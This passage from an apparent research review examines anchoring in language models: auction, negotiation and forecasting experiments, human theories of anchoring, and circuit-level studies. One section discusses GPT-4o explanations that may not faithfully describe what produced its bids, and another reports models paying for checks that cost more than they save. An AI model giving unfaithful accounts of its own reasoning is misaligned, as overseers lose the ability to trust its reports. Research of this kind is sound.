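The most obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore the number. Lou and Sun tried this and step-by-step reasoning, and Jhang reports that anchoring in the stronger models persisted despite both. Huang and colleagues tested several strategies and found that reasoning reduced the effect the most, but none eliminated it. These results come from older models, and it is unclear how far they apply to current ones.

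Half of the prompts in Bose's experiment told gpt-oss-120B that the study was about anchoring bias, which is close to a warning. With this statement, the index for invented quantities rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. Warnings don't work reliably on people either, but even if the model discounted the anchor, it had no other figure to use instead. The sceptical personality lowered the index by only about 0.05 without the warning and 0.03 with it.

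Jhang instead asked for five estimates with a weight for each and took the weighted average, on the theory that a model that has to consider several possibilities may rely less on the first one. For random numbers, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120B, but both changes are well within the range of chance. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model used for the formal test, there was almost no anchoring to remove, and the change was not significant.

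In a small pilot, Jhang also changed the answer scale. GPT-4o-mini had to combine figures for two groups into an overall percentage while ignoring a high or low anchor. With five estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, its answers were 3.3 percentage points higher after the high anchor than after the low one. On a scale from 0 to 13, converted back to percentages, the gap was 0.9 points. Each condition had only four problems, so the result is worth following up but doesn't yet establish a remedy. If it holds up, the reason may be that a number on one scale is harder to reuse on another, much as people are less affected by an anchor that measures something different from the answer.

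Huang and colleagues suggest adding more balanced information to the prompt, so that the anchor is not the only number the model can use. This might work for a random anchor, but the extra numbers would have to be chosen carefully, since each could become an anchor itself.

Telling a model truthfully that a number is random may reduce anchoring more than telling it to resist bias. In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed no warning about anchoring and were told only where the number came from. That description gave them a reason to ignore the number, whereas a general instruction to avoid anchoring leaves a model to work out which numbers are relevant. But the experiment didn't test the same numbers without a description, so it can't show how much the description helped.

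A more dependable solution is to keep the number out of the prompt. People can't forget an anchor on request, but a developer can ask a model the question again in a new conversation without it. Jhang notes that Christian and Mazor (2026) distinguish telling a model to ignore information from preventing it from seeing the information. Their work concerns discrimination and flattery, not anchoring. Leaving a number out makes sense only if someone already knows it is irrelevant, and InfoBid's tier average was relevant.

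## Language-model bidders and negotiators in other experiments

Calling GPT-4o's use of the tier average "anchoring" suggests that models and people behave in the same way. One way to check this is to compare them on tasks that researchers have given to both. In auctions, models and people often make errors of similar size but in opposite directions. They look more alike in negotiations, where a high opening price can raise the final price without distorting anyone's judgement.

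### Similar errors in opposite directions

Shah and colleagues ran five models through seven kinds of auction and compared them with people. Most published experiments report only summaries of human bids, so Shah and colleagues simulated human bidders to match those summaries. In Li's 2017 experiment, for example, about half the people bid their value and 40 per cent bid more, and the simulated bidders did the same. Many different sets of bids could fit the same summaries, so Shah and colleagues use the human figures only to identify the direction of errors and to rank auctions by difficulty.

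Their scaled deviation, described earlier, is the average absolute error as a percentage of the average benchmark bid (the bid that theory recommends). In a first-price auction with three bidders, the benchmark is two-thirds of the bidder's value, compared with the full value in a second-price auction. A bidder with a value of 30 who bids 24 is therefore 20 per cent too low in the second-price auction and 20 per cent too high in the first-price auction. Her scaled deviation is 20 in both because the measure ignores direction.

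The table shows the results for second-price auctions in which bidders knew their own values. The human figures come from a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, who may have used a slightly different rule for counting bids as "at value".

| Bidder | Scaled deviation | Bids at or within 2% of value | Share of other bids that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 27% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 31% | 19% |
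| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 | 27% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 74% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 4% | 6% |

People mostly overbid, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model that tended to err in the same direction. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly underbid. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, nearly always bid its value.

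In another second-price auction, where bidders' values tended to be high or low together, the scaled deviation was 9.3 for people and 10.7 for GPT-4o, but their errors were mostly in opposite directions. Overbids made up 80 per cent of the human errors, while underbids made up 92 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is therefore a worse stand-in for a person than the deviations alone suggest.

The first-price figures are misleading in a different way. People and GPT-4o both mostly bid too much, and their deviations are also close, at 24.8 and 27.6. But the human figure comes from auctions with five bidders, where the benchmark is 80 per cent of value, and Shah and colleagues describe those people as bidding roughly their full value, which leaves almost no profit. GPT-4o faced only two rivals, so its benchmark was lower, and its deviation implies that it bid around 80 to 85 per cent of its value and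 kept a margin of profit.

### Which auctions are hard

Shah and colleagues argue that models are more useful for predicting which auctions people will find difficult. The table ranks five kinds of auction by the human figures. In the clock auctions, the price rises step by step and bidders decide when to drop out. Bidders in the open version, unlike those in the closed one, are told each time someone drops out.

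| Auction | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 27.6 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Closed clock | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Open clock | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The human and GPT-4o rankings of five auctions by difficulty match in eight of the ten possible pairs, so the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.60. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each score 0.67 on the four auctions with enough data. Llama-3-8B's ranking reverses the human order on the three auctions where it could be scored, and GPT-5-mini makes too few errors for its ranking to be very informative.

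A correlation of 0.60 is weak evidence of a relationship, since a random ordering of five auctions would produce one at least that high about 12 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o's correlation stayed positive every time they resampled the data, but resampling can't make up for having only five auctions.

Agreement about difficulty is also weak evidence of how bidders reach their bids. Suppose one bidder always bids 10 per cent above her value and another always bids 10 per cent below. With three bidders, their bids are 65 and 35 per cent too high in a first-price auction, and each is 10 per cent off in a second-price auction. Both make larger errors in the first-price auction, although they follow opposite rules.

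Bidders in these auctions saw their own value and the range from which the program drew it, but no group average. The study therefore can't establish whether people and models would respond alike to InfoBid's hint, though it does show that a similar result is weak evidence of a similar process.

The study comes close to the human experiments with posted prices in one respect, because GPT-4o played 15 rounds in which it saw all the earlier bids and prices. Its scaled deviation in second-price auctions was 12.8 over the first five rounds and 14.5 over the last five, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, posted prices did not influence people whose values the experimenter had assigned. But Shah and colleagues measured only the size of GPT-4o's errors, so its bids could have drifted toward earlier prices without affecting this comparison.

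The wording of the rules had a clearer effect. When the prompt described a sealed bid as an automatic exit price on a rising clock, GPT-4o's average underbid fell by about half. Gemini 2.0 Flash underbid more with the same wording, and its scaled deviation rose from 5.0 to 9.3.

### When bidders have to estimate the value

InfoBid never gave its bidders both a group figure and private evidence. Shah and colleagues' common-value auctions come closer. The item is worth the same to everyone, between 20 and 29, and each bidder sees a private reading of that value that may be up to 20 too high or too low. The prompt states how the program draws both numbers.

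If a bidder's reading is 35, every value from 20 to 29 is within 20 of it and equally likely, so the best estimate is 24.5, the middle of the range. The bidder would have made the same estimate without the reading. This is true of any reading from 9 to 40, and about 78 per cent of readings fall in that range. A careful bidder would therefore usually ignore its private signal and rely on the public range.

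GPT-4o did not do this. In first-price auctions with four bidders, the winner lost 2.54 on average. With seven bidders, the average loss was 5.55, and no winner made a profit. If the seven-bidder auctions used the same range of values, the average winning bid was about 30, which is more than the item could have been worth.

Economists call this the winner's curse. The highest bid tends to come from whoever has the most exaggerated reading, and that reading is likely to be more exaggerated when there are more bidders. People suffer from it too. In a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, average losses grew from $1.68 with four bidders to $3.68 with seven.

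This result complicates the idea that GPT-4o tends to rely on group information. In InfoBid it adopted the group's average, but here it gave far too little weight to the group's range. In both cases, GPT-4o stayed close to the number that the prompt linked most directly to its own value. Shah and colleagues call the private reading the bidder's "perceived value" in their prompt and never state the figure of 24.5. GPT-4o might have used that figure if the prompt had included it. Adding a stated average to these auctions would be a good test of anchoring, because the correct weight on each number is known.

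GPT-5-mini also made substantial errors in the common-value auctions, with scaled deviations of 30 under first-price rules and 15 under second-price rules. It had bid almost perfectly when it knew its value, so a model that bids well may still estimate values poorly.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports a similar pattern for ChatGPT and DeepSeek. At high valuations, both models lowered their bids somewhat, but not enough to avoid the winner's curse. At low valuations, they made little allowance for the chance that they were underestimating the item. A bidder who stays too close to a noisy private estimate would make both mistakes. Feedback on earlier results made the winner's curse less severe, whereas Shah and colleagues found no sign of learning in their private-value auctions. One possible reason is that overpaying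 for an item is easier to notice than bidding slightly too low.

Another ICLR paper, *Do Language Models Deceive?*, describes models bidding for works of art. The models recognised masterpieces from pictures but gave them very low valuations when the prompt included no provenance records. This may be reasonable caution rather than excessive dependence on supplied information, since a picture of a famous painting could equally well show a copy, and a human buyer would also want to see evidence of provenance.

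### Sellers shown another seller's prices

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared people and models as sellers in second-price auctions. Before each of 60 auctions, the seller chose a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item could be sold) from 0 to 100. In the standard theory, the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. People nevertheless kept raising theirs as the number grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. GPT-4o and two Claude models levelled off between 20 and 26 once there were four bidders.

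The models aren't better at the task in every respect. With a single bidder, only the reserve price keeps the item from selling for nothing, and GPT-4o set it at 2 on average.

Feng and colleagues then gave the models the first 30 rounds of one person's prices and results and had them set prices for the other 30. They measured how far the distribution of each model's prices was from that person's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

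| What the model received | Distance from the person's prices |
|---|---|
| No history | 0.62 |
| History, with instructions to copy the person | 0.31 |
| History, with instructions to maximise profit | 0.40 |
| History and the correct theory, with instructions to maximise profit | 0.40 |

Models that were supposed to maximise profit moved about 70 per cent as far toward the person's prices as models that were supposed to copy them. Explaining the correct theory made no difference. Some movement is reasonable, because a seller could learn from the profits and bidders' valuations in the history. But a seller who knows the best strategy has little left to learn from an amateur's prices. Feng and colleagues did not calculate how much weight the prices deserved, but this movement looks more like anchoring in the strict sense than anything in InfoBid does.

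### A demand signal that every bidder sees

In InfoBid, all the bidders in a tier see the same average. Sheng and Guo (2026), in *Beyond Independent Values*, studied a similar situation in which advertisers' agents compete for a sponsored place in a chatbot's answer. Each agent, usually GPT-4o-mini, received a profile of its brand, the user's query and one of five descriptions of current demand, from "very weak" to "very strong". Competing brands saw the same description, and each agent bid without seeing the others' bids.

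In the main experiment, the correlation between two brands' bids on the same query was +0.66. When Sheng and Guo held the query and the demand level fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01, so the bids were correlated only because the agents had read the same description.

The prompt strongly affected how closely they moved together. The table shows some of the versions Sheng and Guo tried. The middle column compares one brand's bids on queries from people ready to buy with its bids on queries from people who only wanted information.

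| Prompt | Bids for ready buyers ÷ bids for information seekers | Correlation between brands |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the brand, judged freely | 0.98 | +0.78 |
| Figures on how often users buy | 8.56 | +0.41 |
| The same figures, with step-by-step calculation | 6.71 | +0.06 |

The two prompts that gave correlations of +0.78 and +0.06 differ in more than the instruction to calculate. Adding that instruction to an otherwise similar prompt lowered the correlation from +0.41 to +0.06. It also pushed 80 per cent of bids down to 10 cents or less, which left less room for demand to affect them.

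The agents that judged freely did not necessarily use the demand signal better. They followed the demand level closely but bid no more for someone about to buy boots than for someone reading about them, whereas a sensible advertiser would consider both demand and intent to buy. Sheng and Guo's queries have no true values to compare the bids with, so we can't tell which agents gave demand the right weight. But that weight depends on both the model and the prompt, so GPT-4o's behaviour in InfoBid could have been quite different if Yin had asked it to work out its expected value before bidding.

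### Opening offers in negotiations

A negotiator's opening price is a reference value chosen to influence the other side. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena and tested models that are now several generations old. In one game, a GPT-4 seller with a production cost between 20 and 40 bargained with a GPT-4 buyer whose maximum price was between 60 and 80. Neither was given the other's figure. Over 100 games, higher opening prices went with higher final prices (rank correlation 0.716).

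Bianchi and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also found that both sides tended to split the difference between the last two offers. That habit alone can produce the effect. Suppose the seller opens at 60 and the buyer offers 40. If each new offer is the average of the previous two, the next ones are 50, 45 and 47.5, and the price settles at about 46.7. If the seller opens at 75 instead and the buyer still offers 40, the price settles at about 51.7. The final price rises by a third of the increase in the opening price, even though neither side has changed its mind about what the item is worth.

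Splitting the difference can still be a mistake. When Bianchi and colleagues gave the buyer a willingness to pay about ten times the seller's cost, it offered more than the seller's opening price 41 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. A buyer in this game has no good reason to offer more than the asking price. This one seems to have been splitting the difference between the asking price and its own valuation.

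A buyer can also learn something about the seller's cost from the opening price. If sellers typically open at twice their cost, a buyer who hears 80 can infer a cost of 40 and should expect to pay more than one who hears 50. The seller's cost varied from game to game in NegotiationArena, and sellers with high costs had reason to open high and to hold out for more. Some of the 0.716 correlation may therefore come from costs rather than from any influence of the opening price.

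In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over the same 161 items with and without telling the seller to open above its target price, which removed the effect of costs. They scored each deal from the buyer's side, where 1 meant the buyer got its target price and 0 meant it paid the most it should accept. The table shows how much the score fell when the seller opened high.

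| Buyer | Fall in score | Fall when the buyer knew about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring. This holds throughout for QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, but o1 lost as much as GPT-4o unless the prompt warned it about the seller's tactic.

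An unwarned buyer can reasonably take a high opening price as a sign that the seller wants more, but a buyer who has been warned that the seller is inflating the price should discount it. With the warning, QwQ did as well as it had against an ordinary seller, while GPT-4o recovered only a small part of its loss. GPT-4o's remaining loss of 0.32 is therefore better evidence of anchoring in the strict sense than its loss without the warning, though the warning didn't reveal how much the seller had inflated the price.

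Even that loss may not be due entirely to the opening price. In one negotiation over an apartment, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300 although the opening price rose by only $200, which suggests that the instruction also made the seller bargain harder. An experiment could isolate the effect of the opening price by having a program choose it at random and tell the buyer so. A seller with the same instructions every time would then handle the rest of the negotiation.

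## What produces the shift in people and in models

Knowing what causes anchoring would help predict when it will happen and show how to prevent it. If people start from a number and stop adjusting too soon, more time should help them. If they take the number as a hint, telling them it is random should help more. Psychologists have proposed several such accounts, and most of them predict estimates near the number people have seen, whereas GPT-4o's quoted bids matched the number exactly.

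### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman originally proposed that people start at the anchor and move away from it, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich looked for this process in questions where people supply their own anchor. For example, a person who is asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, knowing that the answer is lower.

Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, had people nod or shake their heads while they answered. Nodding was meant to make them readier to accept a value. People who nodded stopped closer to the anchor when they had come up with it themselves, but head movements made no difference when the experimenter supplied it. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) also reports that people adjust, usually by too little, from anchors they generate and know to be wrong, but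 not from uncertain anchors that someone else provides.

Epley and Gilovich later proposed, in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), that people adjust too little because they stop at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are willing and able to look for a better one. Suppose someone thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −10°C and −40°C. If she adjusts down from 0°C, she stops at −10°C, and if she adjusts up from −100°C, she stops at −40°C. Her two estimates differ by the width of her plausible range, so more extreme anchors would not widen the gap. An anchor already inside the range needs no adjustment.

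The contrast between anchors people generate themselves and anchors they are given may be misleading. Simmons and colleagues (2010) concluded that people do adjust from supplied anchors but are often unsure which way to go. If some people who try harder move up and others move down, the average hardly changes, so it doesn't reveal the effect of their extra effort.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In the largest, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's set, and some of these people had a limit of seven seconds per question. The hurried group took about 4 seconds per question and the others about 10, yet the anchors affected both groups about equally. Across all four studies, the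 correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

One of the four studies, in which people judged how many letters of a certain kind they had seen, was a poor test because it produced no anchoring for time pressure to strengthen. The results also make a slow, steady adjustment away from the anchor unlikely. They are still compatible with an adjustment that takes only a second or two, or one that goes back and forth, which Röseler and colleagues now think more promising. FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of repeated studies, lists two attempts to replicate the 2006 experiments, one that failed and one with mixed results.

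### Retrieving facts and stretching scales

Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that an anchor affects which facts come to mind, a theory called selective accessibility. *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates it with the question of whether the average annual temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. To answer, people consider whether it might be 20°C, so they think of warm days. Those days are still on their minds when they make their own estimate, so it comes out too high.

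The theory predicts that the anchor makes related ideas easier to retrieve, even in a different task. Mussweiler and Strack reported that people recognised summer-related words faster after considering a high temperature, and winter-related words faster after considering a low one. Other researchers later failed to reproduce this result, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. However, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, a recent conference paper, defends both processes, as its title suggests.

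Selective accessibility is a particularly weak explanation of anchoring when people have few facts to retrieve. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports anchoring in people's estimates of quantities they could see. They had little to remember, so selective retrieval is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the numbers on a scale, not their impression of the object. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes their experiments, in which estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds affected people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating the raccoon's weight on a seven-point scale did not. If the effect came from thinking about light animals, the seven-point scale should have produced it too. After people think about a light animal's weight in pounds, 1,000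 pounds may sound enormous, so a smaller number seems enough for a giraffe.

As *Variations on Anchoring* points out, this account also predicts that comparing the target with another object without giving a number will not cause anchoring.

However, *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the theory. Between seeing each anchor and making the estimate it was supposed to influence, people answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale. If recent numbers set the meaning of the scale, these questions should have outweighed the anchor. But the anchor still had a robust effect, and the number people considered immediately before their estimate had little influence.

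### Taking hints and saving effort

*Anchoring Revisited* also describes an explanation based on ordinary conversation. People expect an experimenter to be cooperative, so they assume that the number in the question is near the right answer. On this account, they reason soundly from a false premise. The account predicts that anchoring will disappear when people can see that the number is random. It did disappear when people rolled a die before pricing a bottle of wine, but not when they watched a wheel of fortune.

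Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) argued that anchoring can be a rational way to save effort. In their model, as *Pause before action* explains it, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. The change is more likely to go through if the new value is probable and the current one is not. In the simplest version of this procedure, the chance of accepting a change is:

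chance of accepting = the smaller of 1 and (probability of new value ÷ probability of current value)

A person who follows this rule always accepts a move to a more probable value, and has a 50% chance of accepting a move to a value that is half as probable. With enough steps, the estimate no longer depends on where it started. But each step takes time, so it can make sense to stop while the anchor still has some influence.

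Suppose a person starts from an anchor 100 units from the best estimate. Each step of adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining distance on average, and the effort of a step is as bad as 2 units of error. The first step removes about 10 units, so it is worth taking. Once the estimate is within 20 units, another step would remove less than 2, and the person should stop. If the effort were twice as bad, the person should stop 40 units away. The theory therefore predicts that people anchor more when their time is more valuable and less when errors matter more.

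*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model that updates its beliefs by drawing samples. If it draws only a few, its beliefs stay close to an external anchor. If it instead starts from its last prediction, it tends to repeat that prediction. Drawing few samples could therefore cause both anchoring and stubbornness.

Lieder and colleagues also reported an experiment in which people relied more on anchors when they were penalised for taking longer. Röseler and colleagues doubt that the effect was anchoring, because the task was so different from the usual anchoring tasks. Röseler and colleagues' own results under time pressure are a problem for this theory, since people who have to stop early should end up closer to the anchor whether or not stopping early is rational.

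No single account explains all the human results, and several of these processes may contribute. Simmons and colleagues consider adjustment and selective accessibility complementary.

### Tracing a number through a model

Researchers can test causes more directly in a language model if its developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. They can record the model's internal states, change one and run the model again.

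A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, and another part processes each token separately.

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the anchor matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring and ran each one in three ways:

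1. They ran the prompt normally and saved the activations.
2. They added random noise to important tokens, such as the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", and recorded how this changed the probabilities of the next token in the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one of the saved activations. If the probabilities moved back toward normal, the answer depended on information in that activation.

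The anchor tokens mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. Even there, they were generally no more important than the words that named the subject of the question. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" to the comparison question hardly mattered, so a tendency to stay consistent with that reply probably does not explain the anchoring on these questions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning mainly in the early layers, but their result doesn't quite show this. Attention can move information about the anchor to the position where the answer forms. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor's original position will make little difference, even if later layers still use the information. The method also measures any change in the answer's probabilities, including changes unrelated to movement toward the anchor.

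Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), studied the connections between a model's components instead. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, each with nine options that included the correct answer and the anchors. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor, and a control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number. Their measure was:

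*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. Each drop of 1 in *m* multiplies the odds of the anchor option against the correct one by about 2.7. High anchors lowered *m* by 7.1 on average in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, which multiplies those odds by about 1,200. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, *m* fell by only 0.31, which multiplies them by about 1.4.

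The researchers then ranked the connections by how much each seemed to contribute to this fall. To check a ranking, they kept the top connections at their control-run values and gave everything else its value from the anchored run. If *m* stayed close to its control value, the top connections accounted for most of the anchor's effect. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best ranking method preserved 92 to 97 per cent of the gap between the two runs. Ranking whole components instead of connections worked much less well, so the effect does not seem to come from a few "biased" parts.

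The important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Huang and colleagues tested one of these Llama models, and the two studies agree on it. But the Qwen results suggest that anchoring in the early layers is a feature of Llama and not of language models in general.

High and low anchors acted through nearly the same layers and shared about two-thirds of their top connections. Connections chosen with low anchors also worked almost as well for high ones. This looks more like a general route from a number in the prompt to the answer than like retrieving different facts for high and low numbers, although one route could in principle retrieve both kinds of fact.

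The multiple-choice format may have helped create this route. The anchor appeared in both the slot-machine sentence and the list of options, so the model could favour an option simply because it matched a number earlier in the prompt. A bidder that writes its own figure cannot do this, because it is not given a list of options.

Further training can also change which connections matter. For low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections in the base Qwen model preserved 92 per cent of the gap. When the researchers chose the connections using the instruction-tuned version instead, the figure fell to 29 per cent. A developer who removed anchoring by editing particular connections would therefore need to check for it again after any further training.

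Valencia-Clavijo's method in *Anchors in the Machine* uses only inputs and output probabilities. It divides the prompt into an opening scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate and the anchor. The first three parts can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, the method measures how much adding the anchor changes an answer's log probability. The average of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power.

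In one of the six small models, GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor usually raised the estimate while the anchor's average contribution fell. This can happen because Valencia-Clavijo averages the contribution over every answer from 0 to 100 per cent. If a high anchor makes low answers much less likely and leaves high ones unchanged, the average contribution falls but the estimate rises. If it makes every answer twice as likely, the average contribution rises but the estimate stays the same. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much the anchor shifts the estimate, and Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that it shows the model's internal mechanism.

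Outside researchers can't use patching or circuit analysis on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights. The models in these three studies were much smaller, and none of the experiments included a number like the tier average, which the model had good reason to use.

### Which account fits a copied average

The high-tier bidder described earlier bid its average to the last decimal place, and Yin quotes a low-tier bidder that did the same with an average of about 0.178. If either bidder had moved even slightly from the average toward its own estimate, its bid would not have matched the average. Selective retrieval and scale distortion don't predict an exact match either, since both should produce estimates that are only near the anchor.

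The theory that people adjust from an anchor until they reach a plausible value predicts an exact match when the anchor itself is plausible, as the tier average was. But in that case the bidder makes no adjustment, and the theory implies only that the bidder accepted a reasonable number.

A bidder that copied the disclosed figure would match it exactly, and so would one that reasoned correctly. The program draws all the values in the same way, and a bidder with no private signal has no reason to think its own value is higher or lower than the others in its tier. Each bidder in the tier should therefore expect the same value. These expected values must average to the disclosed figure, so each one equals it.

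A model could also do both, by working out that the average is the best estimate and then copying it from the prompt. A test can distinguish reasoning from mere copying by disclosing a number that is not the best estimate of the bidder's own value. Suppose a high-tier bidder learns only that the low tier averages 0.2. Since values are evenly spread, the threshold is probably about 0.4, and the bidder should estimate its own value at about 0.7. A bidder that merely copies would bid 0.2.

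InfoBid contains some evidence that GPT-4o could do more than copy. The model estimated 0.5 when it had no information about its value and about 0.75 when it knew only that the value was high, and neither figure was in the prompt. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4o also reasoned correctly when the average was available, but doesn't prove it, because a model that can work out an estimate may still copy one from the prompt.

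The explanation based on hints seems to carry over from people to models better than the others. It predicts that a model will follow a number more closely when the prompt gives a reason to trust that number, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Jhang's experiment. It also fits InfoBid, whose auctioneer presents the average as information about the bidder's own group. Training on human conversation, in which people usually mention numbers for a reason, could produce this pattern even if the model has nothing like a person's expectations about a speaker.

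Selective retrieval fits the results from models less well, because gpt-oss-120B followed anchors most closely when Bose asked about invented commodities, for which it had no facts to retrieve. The bidders in InfoBid had no stored facts about their values either. Huang and colleagues do see a partial analogy with selective retrieval in the influence of the words "higher" and "lower".

The theory of rational effort explains little about a model that answers immediately, because such a model normally does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however serious a mistake would be. The theory may apply better to reasoning models, which can write more before they answer. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed false numbers described as "reliable" less at high effort than at low effort, though the difference was uncertain.

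Scale distortion remains largely untested in models. In Jhang's small pilot, changing the answer scale seemed to weaken anchoring, but this result is consistent with both scale distortion and copying.

### What a model's explanation is worth

GPT-4o's explanation of its InfoBid bid describes the correct inference, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced the bid. The best strategy in a second-price auction is so well documented that a model could state it even if something else had produced the bid.

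Bose reports that when gpt-oss-120B went along with the group's wrong answer in the conformity test, it stated which line was correct and wrote that it was following the consensus. Bose calls this a generated explanation and "not a window onto mechanism", but still takes it as evidence that the model had not simply misjudged the lines. An explanation can therefore show what information a model was able to produce, even if it doesn't show which information determined the answer.

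The InfoBid explanations have the same limits. All five that Yin quotes contain almost the same statement, that the best strategy is to bid one's true value. One comes from the bidder that estimated its value at about 0.7 and then bid 0.661. Because GPT-4o stated this rule whether or not its bid followed it, the statement is poor evidence of what caused the bid.

Yin also observes that the explanations never mention rivals' values or likely behaviour, yet suggests that high-tier bidders may have underbid because they were aware of intense competition. That suggestion is probably wrong if the explanations are faithful, but if they aren't, we can infer little from the fact that they don't mention rivals.

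Reasoning that a model writes before its answer deserves somewhat more weight, because it can influence the answer. Huang and colleagues used a language model to search DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for explicit mentions of the anchor. These were less common on questions where R1 showed little anchoring, so the reasoning was related to the behaviour. But a model can mention the anchor and then reject it, or be influenced by it without mentioning it.

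People's own accounts have similar weaknesses. Few of the estate agents in the house-price experiment named the asking price as a main consideration, although it affected their valuations. In Epley and Gilovich's 2001 study, people described adjusting only from anchors they had generated themselves, but Simmons and colleagues later found that people also adjust from supplied anchors.

GPT-4o wrote that it used the average because its own value was in that tier. Changing a number's stated source, as Jhang did, would also test this explanation. If GPT-4o still bid the same number, to sixteen decimals, when the prompt called it random, there would be little reason to believe the explanation.

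## Reliance on supplied figures and its cost when they are wrong

The auctioneer in InfoBid reported averages truthfully, so bidders had good reason to trust them. Outside a simulation, agents act on figures that are usually about right and sometimes badly wrong, such as analysts' forecasts, search results and other models' scores. An agent relies on a figure when it acts on that figure instead of its own estimate, and its reliance is calibrated when it matches how reliable the figure is.

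### What calibrated reliance requires

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, treat a model's reliance on a partner as calibrated when the model makes the choice with the lowest expected cost. They built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner over three stages and can accept the partner's work, pay to check it, help the partner or do without it. The prompt states the costs and the rules that govern the partner's performance, so a program can calculate the expected cost of each choice, including its effects on later stages.

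A model that checks everything is not calibrated, because a check can cost more than it saves. In one scenario, testing a source cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran the test. Many of the unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed the best next step.

A model can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy was to keep the basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract if the partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the performance contract after a success and chose a still more protective one after a failure. They were rightly more cautious after a failure, but too cautious in both cases.

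GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56.5 to 81.5 per cent for the other models. Some mistakes had little to do with estimating the partner's reliability. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

### Analysts' forecasts and market prices

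An average of many forecasts is the closest everyday counterpart to InfoBid's tier average, but it can be wrong. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 fairly small open models read companies' quarterly reports and forecast each company's next earnings per share. The models always saw the average of analysts' forecasts. One prompt asked for a forecast outright. The other asked only for an adjustment to that average, and told the model to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the report gave strong evidence for a change.

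The second prompt raised the share of forecasts that fell within the range of analysts' forecasts from 41.1 to 59.5 per cent. But it also raised the average error by 10.8, measured against the earnings that companies later reported.

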